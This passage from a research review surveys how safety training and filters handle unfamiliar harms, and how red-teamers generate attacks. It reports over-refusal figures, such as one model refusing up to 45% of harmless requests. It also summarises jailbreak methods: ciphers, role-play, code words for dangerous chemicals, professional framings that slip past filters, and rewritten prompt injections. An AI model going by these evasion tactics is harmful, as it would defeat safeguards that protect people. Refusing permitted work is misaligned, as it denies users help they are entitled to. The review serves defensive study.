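Some of the measured over-refusal may be reasonable caution. Human reviewers agreed with the harmless label on only 65% of the matched requests, and the researchers' judge classified about 20% of OR-Bench as harmful. When the researchers counted only complete refusals, most of the increase from the first stage disappeared, because many of the answers were partial or hedged.

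A model that resists attacks can also refuse many harmless requests. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B gave harmful answers to at most 0.5% of the original and translated requests, but it refused 32% of the matched harmless requests on one test set and 45% on the other. Qwen3.5 27B was about as resistant to attack but refused only 3.5% and 17% of them, so a low attack success rate doesn't require that much over-refusal.

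### More categories, more wordings or better reasoning?

Researchers disagree about how best to improve coverage. Wu and colleagues argue for varying the wording, intents and jailbreak tactics, and report that each kind of variety improves safety independently. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* puts more weight on quantity and on contrasting harmful prompts with harmless ones. It found that 2,000 safety examples helped a good deal, but its models needed up to 60,000 to handle more than 95% of harmful and harmless prompts satisfactorily. Del Pinal and colleagues focus more on the principles behind the answers.

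There is fairly direct evidence that varied wording helps. Wu and colleagues had a model rewrite their training requests in simpler vocabulary while keeping the intent, then trained Llama 3.1 8B separately on 3,000 examples of each version. Averaged over seven test sets, the share of answers with the maximum harm score fell from 27% before training to 19% with the simplified requests and 12% with the originals. Both versions were meant to cover the same harms, so the originals' more varied wording seems to have reduced the share by a further 7 points, almost as much as the 8 points from training on the simplified requests. But simplifying a request could also remove details of its intent, which would make the effect of wording look larger than it is.

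For more categories, the strongest argument is that the broad models of Del Pinal and colleagues beat the narrow ones with the same number of examples. But an even spread of intents doesn't always produce a safer model. Wu and colleagues sorted several datasets into 100 categories and measured how evenly each covered them, using the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of requests in category i. A dataset with entropy H is as varied as one spread evenly over 2ᴴ categories. By this measure, *TRIDENT* is equivalent to about 74 equal categories and an older dataset called AttaQ to about 34. Yet Llama 3.1 8B did equally well on HarmBench after training on 3,000 examples from either, with 2% and 1% of answers at the maximum harm score. *TRIDENT* had a clearer advantage on persona attacks, at 9% against 19%, but that version of the dataset also contained disguised requests, including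 personas.

HarmBench mostly covers familiar harms, so it may not detect the benefit of more categories. Harms outside the 100 categories also remain untested.

The most appealing argument is that better reasoning lets a model apply its safety policy to new harms, but this argument has the least relevant evidence. OpenAI's safe-completion training judges whether the model's answer is safe instead of teaching it to refuse certain requests outright. In a controlled comparison, models trained this way were at least as safe as refusal-trained models in all four harm categories and gave more helpful answers. A production version of GPT-5 trained this way was also safer than the older o3 model in every category. But these were all standard categories (illicit behaviour, sexual content, hate and sensitive information). The results show that the method handles known harms well, but they don't show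 that the model can apply its policy to a harm that the policy omits.

Del Pinal and colleagues found tentative evidence that the principles used in safety training affect how well it transfers to new harms. They revised the training answers using four written constitutions, based on duties, consequences, virtues and subordination to humans. The virtue-based constitution produced the safest of the broadly trained models, while the consequence-based one produced the safest of the models trained only on harassment. Two sets of principles can therefore produce different results on new harms even if they work about equally well on familiar ones. However, the study used a single 7-billion-parameter model, so it doesn't establish which principles generalise best.

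Judges can also mislabel poor writing as harmful. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that some fine-tuned models answered safety questions with a single letter because they had learned the multiple-choice format. Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. A training method that damages a model's writing could therefore make the model look worse at refusing than it is.

Present evidence suggests that varying the form of requests in training works better against disguises, while adding categories of harm helps with neglected harms. It is unclear whether reasoning reduces the need for either. An experiment could settle much of this by training models on equal numbers of examples that vary only the wording, only the intent or only the reasoning in the answers. Researchers would then test every model on a harm removed from all the training sets, in plain and disguised forms,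 and on harmless requests about the same subject.

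## Do safety filters recognise unfamiliar harms?

A developer can retrain a safety filter separately from the model it protects, but the filter's training data still comes from a limited list of harms. Filters can often recognise an unlisted harm if it resembles listed ones. They are much worse at recognising harms that read like ordinary conversation, and the best-tested filters cover only a few subjects.

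### How a filter learns what to block

The usual method starts with prompts that people or language models have labelled. If y is 1 for a harmful prompt x and 0 for a harmless one, and p(x) is the filter's estimate of the probability that x is harmful, training reduces

L = −Σ [y log p(x) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(x))].

The filter then blocks prompts for which p(x) is above some threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful prompts but also blocks more harmless ones. Many studies therefore report F1, which combines recall R (the share of harmful prompts that the filter flags) with precision P (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful):

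F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

A developer can generate prompts from a written constitution instead of collecting them. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the constitution describes classes of allowed and forbidden content. It allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Claude helped write prompts and answers for every class, and Anthropic added translations and versions in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic then trained one classifier to screen users' prompts and another to screen the model's answers. According to the paper, a developer can change the constitution when a new threat appears and generate new training data from it.

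The constitution also limits what the filter learns, because the generator writes examples of the harms listed there and probably concentrates on typical cases. If a developer requests 1,000 violent prompts and only five of them involve arson, making arson a separate subcategory with a quota of 100 would give the filter 20 times as many arson examples.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) makes this argument for finer categories. HaloGuard is an open filter from Astroware AI, which generated the filter's training data from 46 policies divided into 2,940 subcategories. Earlier open filters used roughly 9 to 14 categories. Narrow subcategories also make it easier to write harmless counterexamples. Each harmful subcategory is paired with a harmless one that shares its topic and much of its vocabulary, so a request about setting a fire might be paired with one about investigating a fire. The developers disguised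 harmful and harmless requests in the same ways, to stop the filter from treating the disguise itself as a sign of harm.

In an early design, the developers had translated only the harmful prompts, so the filter learned to treat non-Latin scripts as dangerous. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as harmful with near certainty.

The smaller version of HaloGuard has an average F1 of 90.9 on seven public benchmarks, higher than any other open filter in the comparison, including one over 30 times its size. This result doesn't isolate the effect of finer categories, because HaloGuard also differs from the other filters in its harmless twins, languages and training data. Four of the seven benchmarks also come from collections whose training portions supplied example phrasing for HaloGuard's data. Even with 2,940 subcategories, a harm that nobody thought to include gets no examples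 of its own.

### New prompts and omitted topics

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open filters on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate overall, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

These figures mix harmful and harmless prompts in very different proportions. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones. The last two columns of the table use Young's totals to estimate accuracy on harmful prompts alone. They give ranges because the totals don't include each filter's separate results on the ten harmless new prompts.

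| Filter | All public prompts | All new prompts | Harmful public prompts | Harmful new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard and WildGuard caught far fewer of the new harmful prompts. LlamaGuard caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in each set, so its apparent drop of 26 points comes almost entirely from the new set having fewer harmless prompts to classify correctly.

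The new prompts differ from the public ones in framing as well as in the harms they involve, so the drop for Qwen3Guard can't be attributed to the new harms alone. The public prompts include blunt requests, such as one for a script that hijacks computers to mine cryptocurrency. Many of the new ones claim a professional purpose, such as a thesis or a security test. In one, a person claiming to work for a supplier asks how to get into a company's vendor database. Across all ten filters, the error rate was 97% for prompts with a corporate framing and 77% for those with a research framing.

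Some of the labels are also debatable. The new set apparently counts as harmful a question about which household chemicals people should never mix, and it includes a plea for a late refund after a grandmother's death. A filter that lets these through may follow a different policy. The annotators agreed closely with one another, but that doesn't show that the filter's developers intended the same policy. Young also acknowledges that the new prompts may favour styles of attack expected to succeed, and that the results can't prove the filters had trained on the public prompts.

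Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, tested new content more directly. Their filter, LEG, classifies a prompt and highlights the words behind its decision. They trained one version on all of WildGuardMix, a collection of labelled prompts, and another on the same collection without any examples of four randomly chosen topics. The table shows F1 scores on those topics.

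| Topic | Included in training | Left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |
| Disinformation | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and assisting illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |

Leaving out a topic made almost no difference for three of the four topics. For copyright, the loss was larger than the F1 scores make it look. If the test for each topic contained only harmful prompts, precision would be 100% and recall would be F1 / (2 − F1). The share of copyright requests that LEG caught would then have fallen from 77% to about 45%.

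The topics left in training probably explain much of this pattern. They included harmful misinformation, which is close to disinformation, as well as cyberattacks and hate speech, but nothing as close to copyright. If those related topics had also been removed from training, the filter might have done worse on the other three.

The two studies are easier to reconcile if changes in topic are separated from changes in style and labelling. LEG's omitted topics came from the same collection as its training data, so the prompt style and labelling rules stayed the same. Changing the collection lowered performance more than removing most topics did. A LEG model trained on a different dataset, AEGIS 2.0, scored 75.6 on WildGuardMix, compared with 86.9 for a model of the same size trained on WildGuardMix itself. Young's new prompts changed the style, the harms and possibly the labelling rules at once.

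Reliance on warning words could explain both sets of failures. Islam and Surdeanu hid the three words that LEG rated most unsafe in each prompt and classified the prompts again. For the version trained on WildGuardMix and tested on AEGIS 2.0, F1 fell from 83.6 to 46.9. They take this as evidence that the highlighted words drive the decision, but it also means that LEG has trouble when such words are missing. Neither a request for the full text of a novel nor a polite question from a supposed supplier contains alarming words. LEG was also worse at highlighting the relevant words for copyright than for any other topic, even when its training included copyright examples.

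### Policies written after training

Some filters let the operator supply a policy at the time of use. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes one that answers a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether it promotes violence. An operator who learns of a new harm can ask about it immediately.

To test this, the developers wrote a list of 52 harm categories separately from the 73 they had used to generate training data. The new list had different names, groupings and levels of detail. For each category, a language model wrote one text that matched it and another that matched a neighbouring category. For example, the test might check whether Shieldstral wrongly labels a description of a kidnapping as physical violence.

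The table shows how different training data affected the results on a validation set. The last column is estimated from the published figures. The model with no safety training never answered "yes" and was right 37.8% of the time, so about 62% of the texts must have matched the question.

| Training data | Recall | Precision | F1 | Wrong "yes" on a neighbouring harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 46.0% | 90.8% | 61.1 | About 8% |
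| Public datasets and generated examples | 95.0% | 75.9% | 84.4 | About 50% |
| Merged model | 85.7% | 92.0% | 88.7 | About 12% |

Trained on public data alone, Shieldstral missed more than half the matching texts. Adding generated examples more than doubled recall, but partly because the filter labelled texts as matches much more often. A filter that labelled every text a match would have had an F1 of about 77 here, so the rise in F1 from 61.1 to 84.4 overstates how much better Shieldstral became at distinguishing harms. Merging the weights of both versions with those of a general-purpose model brought precision back to slightly above its earlier level but lowered recall to 85.7%.

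The same language models wrote the validation texts and the generated training data, which may have favoured the versions trained on that data. The final test used texts from other models, and the merged version still reached an F1 of 91.3. GPT-OSS-Safeguard, a much larger filter that reasons through the policy before answering, reached 94.1.

This is encouraging evidence that a filter can apply a policy it wasn't trained on, but most of the harms were not really new, since ten of the 12 broadest groups on the test list had a loose counterpart in the training list. An operator also has to think of a harm before writing a question about it.

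### Interference between categories

Training a single filter to detect more kinds of harm may make it worse at detecting some of them. An AI agent that deletes a user's emails without permission, for example, breaks a safety rule even if it writes nothing that looks toxic or criminal. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* that the different standards for judging harms interfere with one another when one model has to learn them all.

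GuardZoo is a benchmark of 32,460 conversations sampled from nine datasets, with 15 harm categories. Three language models agreed completely on the labels for 62% of the conversations, and people decided the rest. The researchers trained specialist filters for five groups of categories and compared them with single filters trained on everything. The table shows F1 averaged over the categories in each group, for filters with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters.

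| Group | Specialist, 0.6B | Single filter, 0.6B | Specialist, 8B | Single filter, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent safety | 94.4 | 80.6 | 93.6 | 83.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 83.7 | 80.6 | 83.7 | 81.4 |
| Physical harm | 78.6 | 73.1 | 80.3 | 78.3 |
| Social risks | 70.7 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 74.2 |
| Non-violent misconduct | 81.5 | 82.6 | 83.3 | 82.8 |

The results support interference most clearly for agent safety, the group least like ordinary content moderation. The advantage was smaller for cybersecurity and physical harm. For social risks and non-violent misconduct, the better approach depended on the filter's size.

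Mo and colleagues combined these specialists into RouteGuard, which uses another model, a router, to decide which of them should examine each conversation. On data from familiar sources, its average category F1 was 71.0, barely above the best single filter's 70.5. When both used a small router, a system with five general filters did slightly better than RouteGuard. Some of the benefit may therefore come from using several models, whether or not they specialise.

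RouteGuard's score fell to 30.4 on two data sources left out of training. The best single filter in that test scored 28.9, and Qwen3Guard-8B scored 19.2. The gain from specialisation was much smaller than the loss from the change of source.

The design also creates a new way to miss an unfamiliar harm, because the router can classify a conversation as harmless and send it to no specialist. The router learned to do this from conversations in the 15 known categories, so a harm outside them could pass without reaching a specialist.

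RouteGuard has a clearer advantage when developers add harms over time. Single filters trained on one group after another got worse at identifying categories. RouteGuard leaves its old specialists unchanged, adds a new one and updates only the router, using a fifth of the data from all groups. It kept more of its earlier performance, but developers must keep some old data to update the router.

### Retraining a filter in use

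A filter can also improve after release if its developer notices what it misses. Ming and colleagues followed Sangfor's filter through six rounds of retraining between April and June 2026, three for new forms of request and three for new kinds of harm.

Each round began with at least 30 examples of a threat that staff had confirmed. Language models used these to write about 4,000 new training examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new form, they rewrote known requests from ten harm categories. For a new harm, they wrote varied requests in that category and harmless requests on the same subject. The harmless examples about gambling, for instance, included content that discourages gambling.

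The table shows F1 on each threat. The third column of scores shows F1 just before the filter trained on that threat, so it measures how much the earlier rounds had helped.

| Threat | What was new | Qwen3Guard-8B | Sangfor's original filter | Just before its own round | After all six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | Form | 93.4 | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.2 |
| Role-play | Form | 86.3 | 84.1 | 87.3 | 97.9 |
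| Mathematical symbols | Form | 77.6 | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |
| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | Content | 21.2 | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.1 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | Content | 55.4 | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | Content | 63.2 | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.2 |

Qwen3Guard, which was not part of this retraining, scored higher on every new form than on any new harm. The losses in the LEG study were small, perhaps because the topics it left out were standard harms similar to others in the training data. Filters built elsewhere, by contrast, may never have treated gambling or claims about territorial sovereignty as harmful. A low score on sovereignty claims may reflect a difference in policy more than a failure to recognise harm. The selection also matters, because Ming and colleagues chose threats that had got past Sangfor's filter and that are difficult for other filters.

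Training the filter on one new harm did little to improve its score on the next. After the filter was trained on territorial misinformation, its score on physical-harm misinformation fell from 71.3 to 70.0. Training on physical-harm misinformation then raised the gambling score by less than five points. Sangfor's developers could fix each weakness once they had found it, but they mostly had to find each one separately.

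The original filter failed differently on gambling and role-play requests, which F1 scores don't show. It caught only 43% of harmful gambling requests and wrongly flagged 18% of harmless ones. With role-play, it caught 97% of harmful requests but also flagged 67% of harmless ones, so it had apparently learned to treat the role-play format itself as a sign of harm. A test that used only harmful role-play requests would have found almost nothing wrong. Retraining cut false alarms on role-play to about 2% and barely changed the share of harmful requests caught.

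Retraining also lowered some scores. The score on LogicBreak, a published attack that uses logical symbols, dropped from 78.2 to 70.8 in the round on territorial misinformation. The gambling round lowered the score on OpenAI's moderation benchmark from 77.8 to 73.8, though scores on two Chinese-language benchmarks rose. Most of these losses were temporary, and the final filter did about as well as the original or better on all six general benchmarks. This is partly because Sangfor trained every version from the same starting model on all the examples it had kept, so training on a new threat didn't erase what the filter had learned about old ones.

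A less obvious regression affected a threat the filter had not yet been trained on. In the role-play round, the developers added a reinforcement learning stage focused on the filter's remaining mistakes. Scores rose on all five threats it had been trained on, but the score on mathematical symbols fell from 73.2 to 68.7. This single case could be chance, but it suggests that improving a filter on known threats can make it slightly worse at an unknown one, and a developer who tests only known threats would not notice.

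Each round took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for Sangfor's older manual process. The automated system handled 14 of the 15 threats that came up during these months. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that generate examples are weak in such languages. The need for 30 examples is a more general limit, because a harm that appears three times a year might never trigger a round, even if each case is serious.

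### Anthropic's narrow filters

Anthropic instead concentrated on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In its first large test of Constitutional Classifiers, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to break a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The company offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and nobody found one. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing to be practical.

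An improved version reduced both drawbacks. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts, it cut attack success from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, an increase small enough to be due to chance. The attack prompts and the training data were both artificial, so the attacks may have been easier to catch than those from determined people.

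The public challenge that followed was a harder test, with eight questions about chemical weapons and 339 participants who spent about 3,700 hours on it. The system held for five days before four participants got through all eight questions. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline. Although the filters' training covered this kind of harm, successful attackers disguised it by using ciphers and role-play or by replacing the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words.

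Participants had an advantage over real attackers because they got feedback from an automatic grader on whether an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged throughout, whereas in normal use it could respond to repeated attempts.

The next version, from January 2026, examines each answer together with its prompt. This makes substitutions easier to spot, because a recipe that mentions "food flavorings" is more clearly harmful when the prompt defines them as a code for chemicals. In human testing, the change cut successful attempts by more than half but needed 50% more computing. Running the check only on suspicious exchanges avoided most of that extra computing.

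| | Prototype | Improved version, February 2025 | January 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human testing | Over 3,000 hours | About 3,700 hours | Over 1,700 hours |
| Universal jailbreaks found | None | One | None |
| Effect on harmless requests | Too many refusals | 0.38 points more refusals | 0.05% refused |
| Extra computing | High | 23.7% | About 1% |

Testers made 198,000 attempts on the newest version and found one serious vulnerability. The hours in the table are not directly comparable because the testers, incentives and protected models differed. Even so, this kind of protection now takes much less computation and shows no sign of having become weaker. Jailbreaks can also make the model's answers worse. Anthropic found that some lowered the model's score on a graduate-level science test from 74% to as low as 32%, although others did less damage.

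None of these tests measured whether the filters recognise harms outside their constitution, which they were not designed to do. A request for help with stalking an ex-partner could therefore pass the filters, leaving any refusal to the model's own safety training. The tests also give little information about obscure weapons questions, because participants in each challenge worked from a short list of questions that the company had chosen.

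### A few subjects or all of them?

Building equally strong filters for every harm would block more harmless requests, because each filter adds its own false alarms. If a developer ran 20 filters that each wrongly blocked a different 0.05% of harmless requests, together they would block 1%. The real figure would probably be higher, because many people ask about scams, medicines or other people's addresses for good reasons.

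Broad filters already raise false alarms. The smaller HaloGuard wrongly flags 4.3% of harmless benchmark prompts and misses 9.5% of harmful ones. Its false alarm rate on ordinary traffic is probably lower, because benchmarks contain many borderline prompts. But if the rate were the same and one message in 10,000 sought some rare harm, the filter would usually catch that message and also flag about 430 harmless ones. A filter with a false alarm rate of 0.05% would flag about five harmless messages.

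A developer can wrongly refuse fewer requests by checking suspicious ones again before refusing them. In Anthropic's two-stage design, the first check can be more sensitive because a false alarm leads only to a closer look. *HaloGuard 1.0* similarly suggests sending uncertain cases to a larger model or a human reviewer. This makes wide screening more practical, but the second check may still miss an unfamiliar harm.

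A developer who cares most about preventing mass casualties can therefore reasonably concentrate on weapons. Anthropic made a similar choice in cybersecurity when it accepted a wide safety margin around Fable 5's filters. But concentrating on weapons leaves less severe harms with weaker protection, and those may be far more common. It also depends on the developer correctly identifying the most severe harms.

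## How can evaluators find harmful requests that nobody has listed?

Evaluators can add harmful requests to a test by generating them from written policies, combining known harms with new circumstances, searching real conversations and asking experts. Generating requests takes little effort, but it mostly produces new versions of harms already named. To find new kinds of harm, evaluators depend more on real conversations and experts.

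### Generating requests from a policy

A policy that bans fraud applies to every fraud, including those nobody has written an example of. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that turns such policies into test requests, called POLARIS, in *Inverting the Shield*. They began with 16 policies from nine AI companies and the prohibitions in four Chinese regulatory documents. A language model split the text into single rules, so a ban on distributing drugs or firearms became two rules. It then picked out the people, objects and actions in each. POLARIS linked these in a network, followed random paths through it to combine parts of different rules, and had a model write a request to fit each path.

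One batch of 28,660 requests took under five hours and cost about $71. POLARIS produced at least one violating request for every rule, which Lu and colleagues report as 100% policy clause coverage. But a rule counts as covered after a single request, no matter how many different harms it includes.

The method's requests broke a rule 92.9% of the time, compared with 88.9% when a model read the policies and wrote requests without the logical steps. At the 92.9% rate, about 2,000 requests in the batch would break no rule. One of the paper's examples is a request for a way an analyst can get around a failed office connection to download a salary report. An honest employee working from home might well ask this. The method also misses harms that its policies don't cover, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge.

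### Jailbreak-Zero

*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons for replacing lists of examples with policies. A fixed list can't include every real risk, somebody has to extend it whenever the definition of harm changes, and a model trained on it may memorise the entries without becoming safer in general.

The researchers use the 14 harm categories of Llama Guard, Meta's safety filter, as their policies. An attacking model receives only a policy's name and description and writes thousands of prompts meant to make the target model violate it in any way. The researchers send each prompt to the target model five times and count a success only if Llama Guard labels all five answers unsafe. They then calculate three measures from the results.

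Risk coverage is the share of policies for which the attacker finds enough distinct successful prompts on a fixed budget. With P policies, L languages and x(p,l) successful prompts for policy p in language l,

Coverage = (1/PL) Σ 1[x(p,l) > N],

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With 10,000 attempts and N set to 1,000, a policy counts as covered if more than 10% of attempts succeed. This is much coarser than coverage of harmful intents, since a thousand prompts about hacking would cover the whole policy on non-violent crimes. As Hu and colleagues note, a high score can mean either a strong attack or a weak model.

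Semantic diversity is the average number of topics per policy, estimated by clustering the embeddings of up to 1,000 successful prompts. Fidelity measures how closely the prompts resemble real users' messages. It relies on perplexity (PPL), which is higher when a language model finds a text harder to predict. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small older model, on user prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and calculated

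Fidelity = (1/P) Σ PPL(real prompts) / PPL(generated prompts for policy p).

The table shows results against Llama 3.1 8B for different versions of the attacker.

| Attacker | Policies covered, of 14 | Average success rate | Topics per policy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 9 | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Not fine-tuned, told to change topic | 8 | 16.3% | 225 | 0.474 |
| Not fine-tuned, steered towards users' style | 8 | 12.6% | 176 | 0.498 |
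| Fine-tuned for success | 13 | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Fine-tuned for success and diversity | 12 | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
| Fine-tuned for success and fidelity | 12 | 50.9% | 169 | 0.553 |
| Fine-tuned for all three | 12 | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

Without fine-tuning, the attacker had fewer successes when it covered more topics or used more natural wording. Fine-tuning it for success alone let it cover four more policies but reduced diversity and fidelity. The last version beat the original attacker on all three measures, though on each measure another fine-tuned version did better. Hu and colleagues suggest prioritising coverage when looking for risks, diversity when producing safety training data, and fidelity when estimating how often a product's real users would get harmful answers.

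The fine-tuning used successful prompts from only nine policies, but success also rose on the other five, which include privacy and elections. With more than about 3,000 examples per policy, success on those five fell again, so an attacking model can evidently overfit to the harms it was trained on, as a safety-trained model can.

Every figure in the table depends on Llama Guard's judgments, which are a weak point. People reviewed the answers to 140 prompts that Llama Guard had counted as successes and found at least one harmful answer for 118 of them. They found none for the other 16%, even though one harmful answer would have been enough to confirm a success.

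Fidelity is also an awkward goal when searching for unusual requests. Rare words tend to raise perplexity, so both unusual subjects and unusual phrasing lower the fidelity score. Fine-tuning for fidelity reduced the number of topics from 182 to 169, which is consistent with this. ShareGPT probably contains few messages from people with serious harmful plans, so a high score mainly means that the prompts resemble ordinary chatbot use.

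### Combining harms with circumstances

A taxonomy gives the evaluator more control over what a generator writes about. The simplest method is to request a fixed number of examples for each category. Without such quotas, category sizes can be very uneven. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used 7,826 harmful intents in 55 subcategories, with 28 to 599 intents in each.

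Quotas don't ensure that the circumstances vary, so an evaluator can also combine each harm with different settings and user aims. For example, 20 harm categories, five settings (home, school, workplace, hospital and online) and four aims (money, revenge, control over someone and hiding an earlier offence) give 20 × 5 × 4 = 400 combinations, such as stalking in a hospital for revenge.

The evaluator can save effort by testing every pair of values instead of every cell. There are 100 pairs of category and setting, 80 of category and aim, and 20 of setting and aim. Each request tests one pair of each kind, so the evaluator needs at least 100 requests. That number is enough if the evaluator writes one request for each pair of category and setting and rotates the four aims among them. Testing every triple takes all 400 cells, because the design has only three attributes.

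The savings grow if the evaluator adds a fourth attribute, such as six styles of wording. The table shows the smallest number of requests that would work.

| Design | Every pair | Every triple | Every combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category, setting and aim | 100 | 400 | 400 |
| The same with six wording styles | 120 | 600 | 2,400 |

Software testers call such a set of tests a covering array. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists several programs that build these arrays, and *TestifAI* (2026) notes that covering larger combinations requires more computing.

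Pairwise testing would probably find a model that helps with any workplace stalking, whatever the user's aim. If the model helps only with stalking in a hospital for revenge, the 100 requests have a one in four chance of including that combination. Even if they include it, a single request may not reveal the problem, because the model's answers vary and each combination covers many intents.

AI systems can fail on combinations of properties that nobody has tested. In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) studied prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads. They described attacks by nine properties with two values each, which gives 512 full combinations and 144 pairs of values. Nine existing benchmarks together missed 19 of these pairs, including 15 of the 36 that combine two less common values.

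Chang and colleagues then had a model rewrite 40 existing attacks to give them three chosen properties. An automatic checker accepted 35 of the new versions on the first attempt and the rest within three attempts. A recent OpenAI model had resisted all 40 originals, but seven of the new versions succeeded against it. These attacks differ from users' harmful requests, and the experiment tested only one combination of properties. But the result shows that a perfect score can depend on which combinations a test includes.

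### Evolving a grid of prompts

An evaluator can also search for the most effective prompt in each cell of a grid. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) popularised this approach for language models, using a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles. The system takes an existing prompt, rewrites it for another cell and keeps the new version if it draws a more harmful answer than the prompt already in that cell. Researchers call this quality-diversity search because it looks for prompts that are effective and different from one another.

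The system chooses the destination cell before rewriting the prompt, and favours cells where it has had little success. This helps counter the generating model's tendency to neglect some categories, but slight variations of one strong prompt can still fill many cells. Samvelyan and colleagues filled the grid both with and without a filter that rejects close copies. Removing the filter raised the success rate from 92% to 99%, but it also raised self-BLEU, a measure of repeated phrasing, from 0.42 to 0.79.

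Their training experiment supports repeating the search instead of reusing its results. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on prompts from 12 grids and tested it on prompts from three others. The attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%, but a new search against the trained model reached 39%. Similarly, the success rate of Jailbreak-Zero's fine-tuned attacker fell only from 48% to 39% after two rounds of adding safety measures to the target and retraining the attacker.

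A grid can also have many filled cells without covering a variety of harmful requests. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) divided prompts into 216 cells by strategy, encoding and length, and filled 36 of them. Every prompt used the same generic placeholder request, to avoid handling harmful content, so the 36 cells show different ways of asking but no variety in harmful intent.

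Any fixed grid also limits the search to the categories its designer chose. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that instead groups prompts by their text as the search proceeds, but this may again separate prompts by wording more than by the harm they request.

### Inflated diversity scores

Three simple measures of a generated test set are the share of cells filled, the average distance between requests and the number of distinct topics:

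F = (cells with at least one request) / (all cells)

D = [2 / n(n − 1)] Σ [1 − cos(e(qᵢ), e(qⱼ))], summed over every pair of requests

K = (clusters of similar requests) + (requests that belong to no cluster)

Here n is the number of requests and e(q) is the embedding of request q. K is how Hu and colleagues count topics.

Suppose a set has ten similar requests, each 0.2 away from every other. An evaluator adds two more that are 0.8 away from those ten and from each other.

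| Test set | Average distance (D) | Topics (K), grouping requests within 0.3 | Topics (K), grouping requests within 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten similar requests | 0.20 | 1 | 10 |
| The same ten and two outliers | 0.39 | 3 | 12 |

The average distance nearly doubles, and the number of topics triples in one column. The two outliers could be new harms, but they could equally be one of the original ten requests written in two ciphers, or two harmless questions. The grouping distance affects the topic count even more than the outliers do. Hu and colleagues also found that their topic counts changed with this setting, although the version trained for diversity always had the highest count.

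The share of cells filled, F, has the same weakness. It rises if a classifier puts a harmless question about how police trace stolen cars in the empty cell for vehicle theft. The average distance is also flawed because a set of two unrelated requests can score higher than a set that covers a hundred harms.

Evaluators can also measure how much an attacker varies its attacks on a single request. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) calculated the average distance between attacks on the same AdvBench request while training an attacking model to maximise success. By the end of each of three runs, this distance had fallen to 61% to 63% of its starting value, while the model's success rate had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. In two of the runs the distance first increased, once to 1.66 times its starting value, so an early check would have missed the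 later fall. Tava also compared prompts of similar length to check whether length affected the measure. Because the researcher supplied the requests, these results don't show how many different harms the attacker can request.

When evaluators compare a new set of requests with an old one, they must decide how similar two requests have to be to count as a match. The table shows how much this choice affected Lu and colleagues' comparison with HarmBench.

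| Maximum distance for a match | HarmBench requests matched by POLARIS | POLARIS requests with no match in HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 45% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 74% | 78% |
| 0.6 | 93% | 35% |

With a strict threshold, POLARIS looks highly original but covers less than half of HarmBench. Loosening the threshold raises coverage to nearly all of HarmBench but makes POLARIS look much less original. These percentages give more weight to requests that are far from others in their own set, which stops groups of near-copies from dominating. However, a familiar request in very odd wording also gets extra weight.

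In *RACC*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to make measures that aren't affected by paraphrases or harmless prompts. They recorded a model's activations on 100 harmful prompts, found the main directions in which those activations varied, and grouped the activations into 32 clusters along these directions. One of their six measures is the share of these clusters that a test set reaches.

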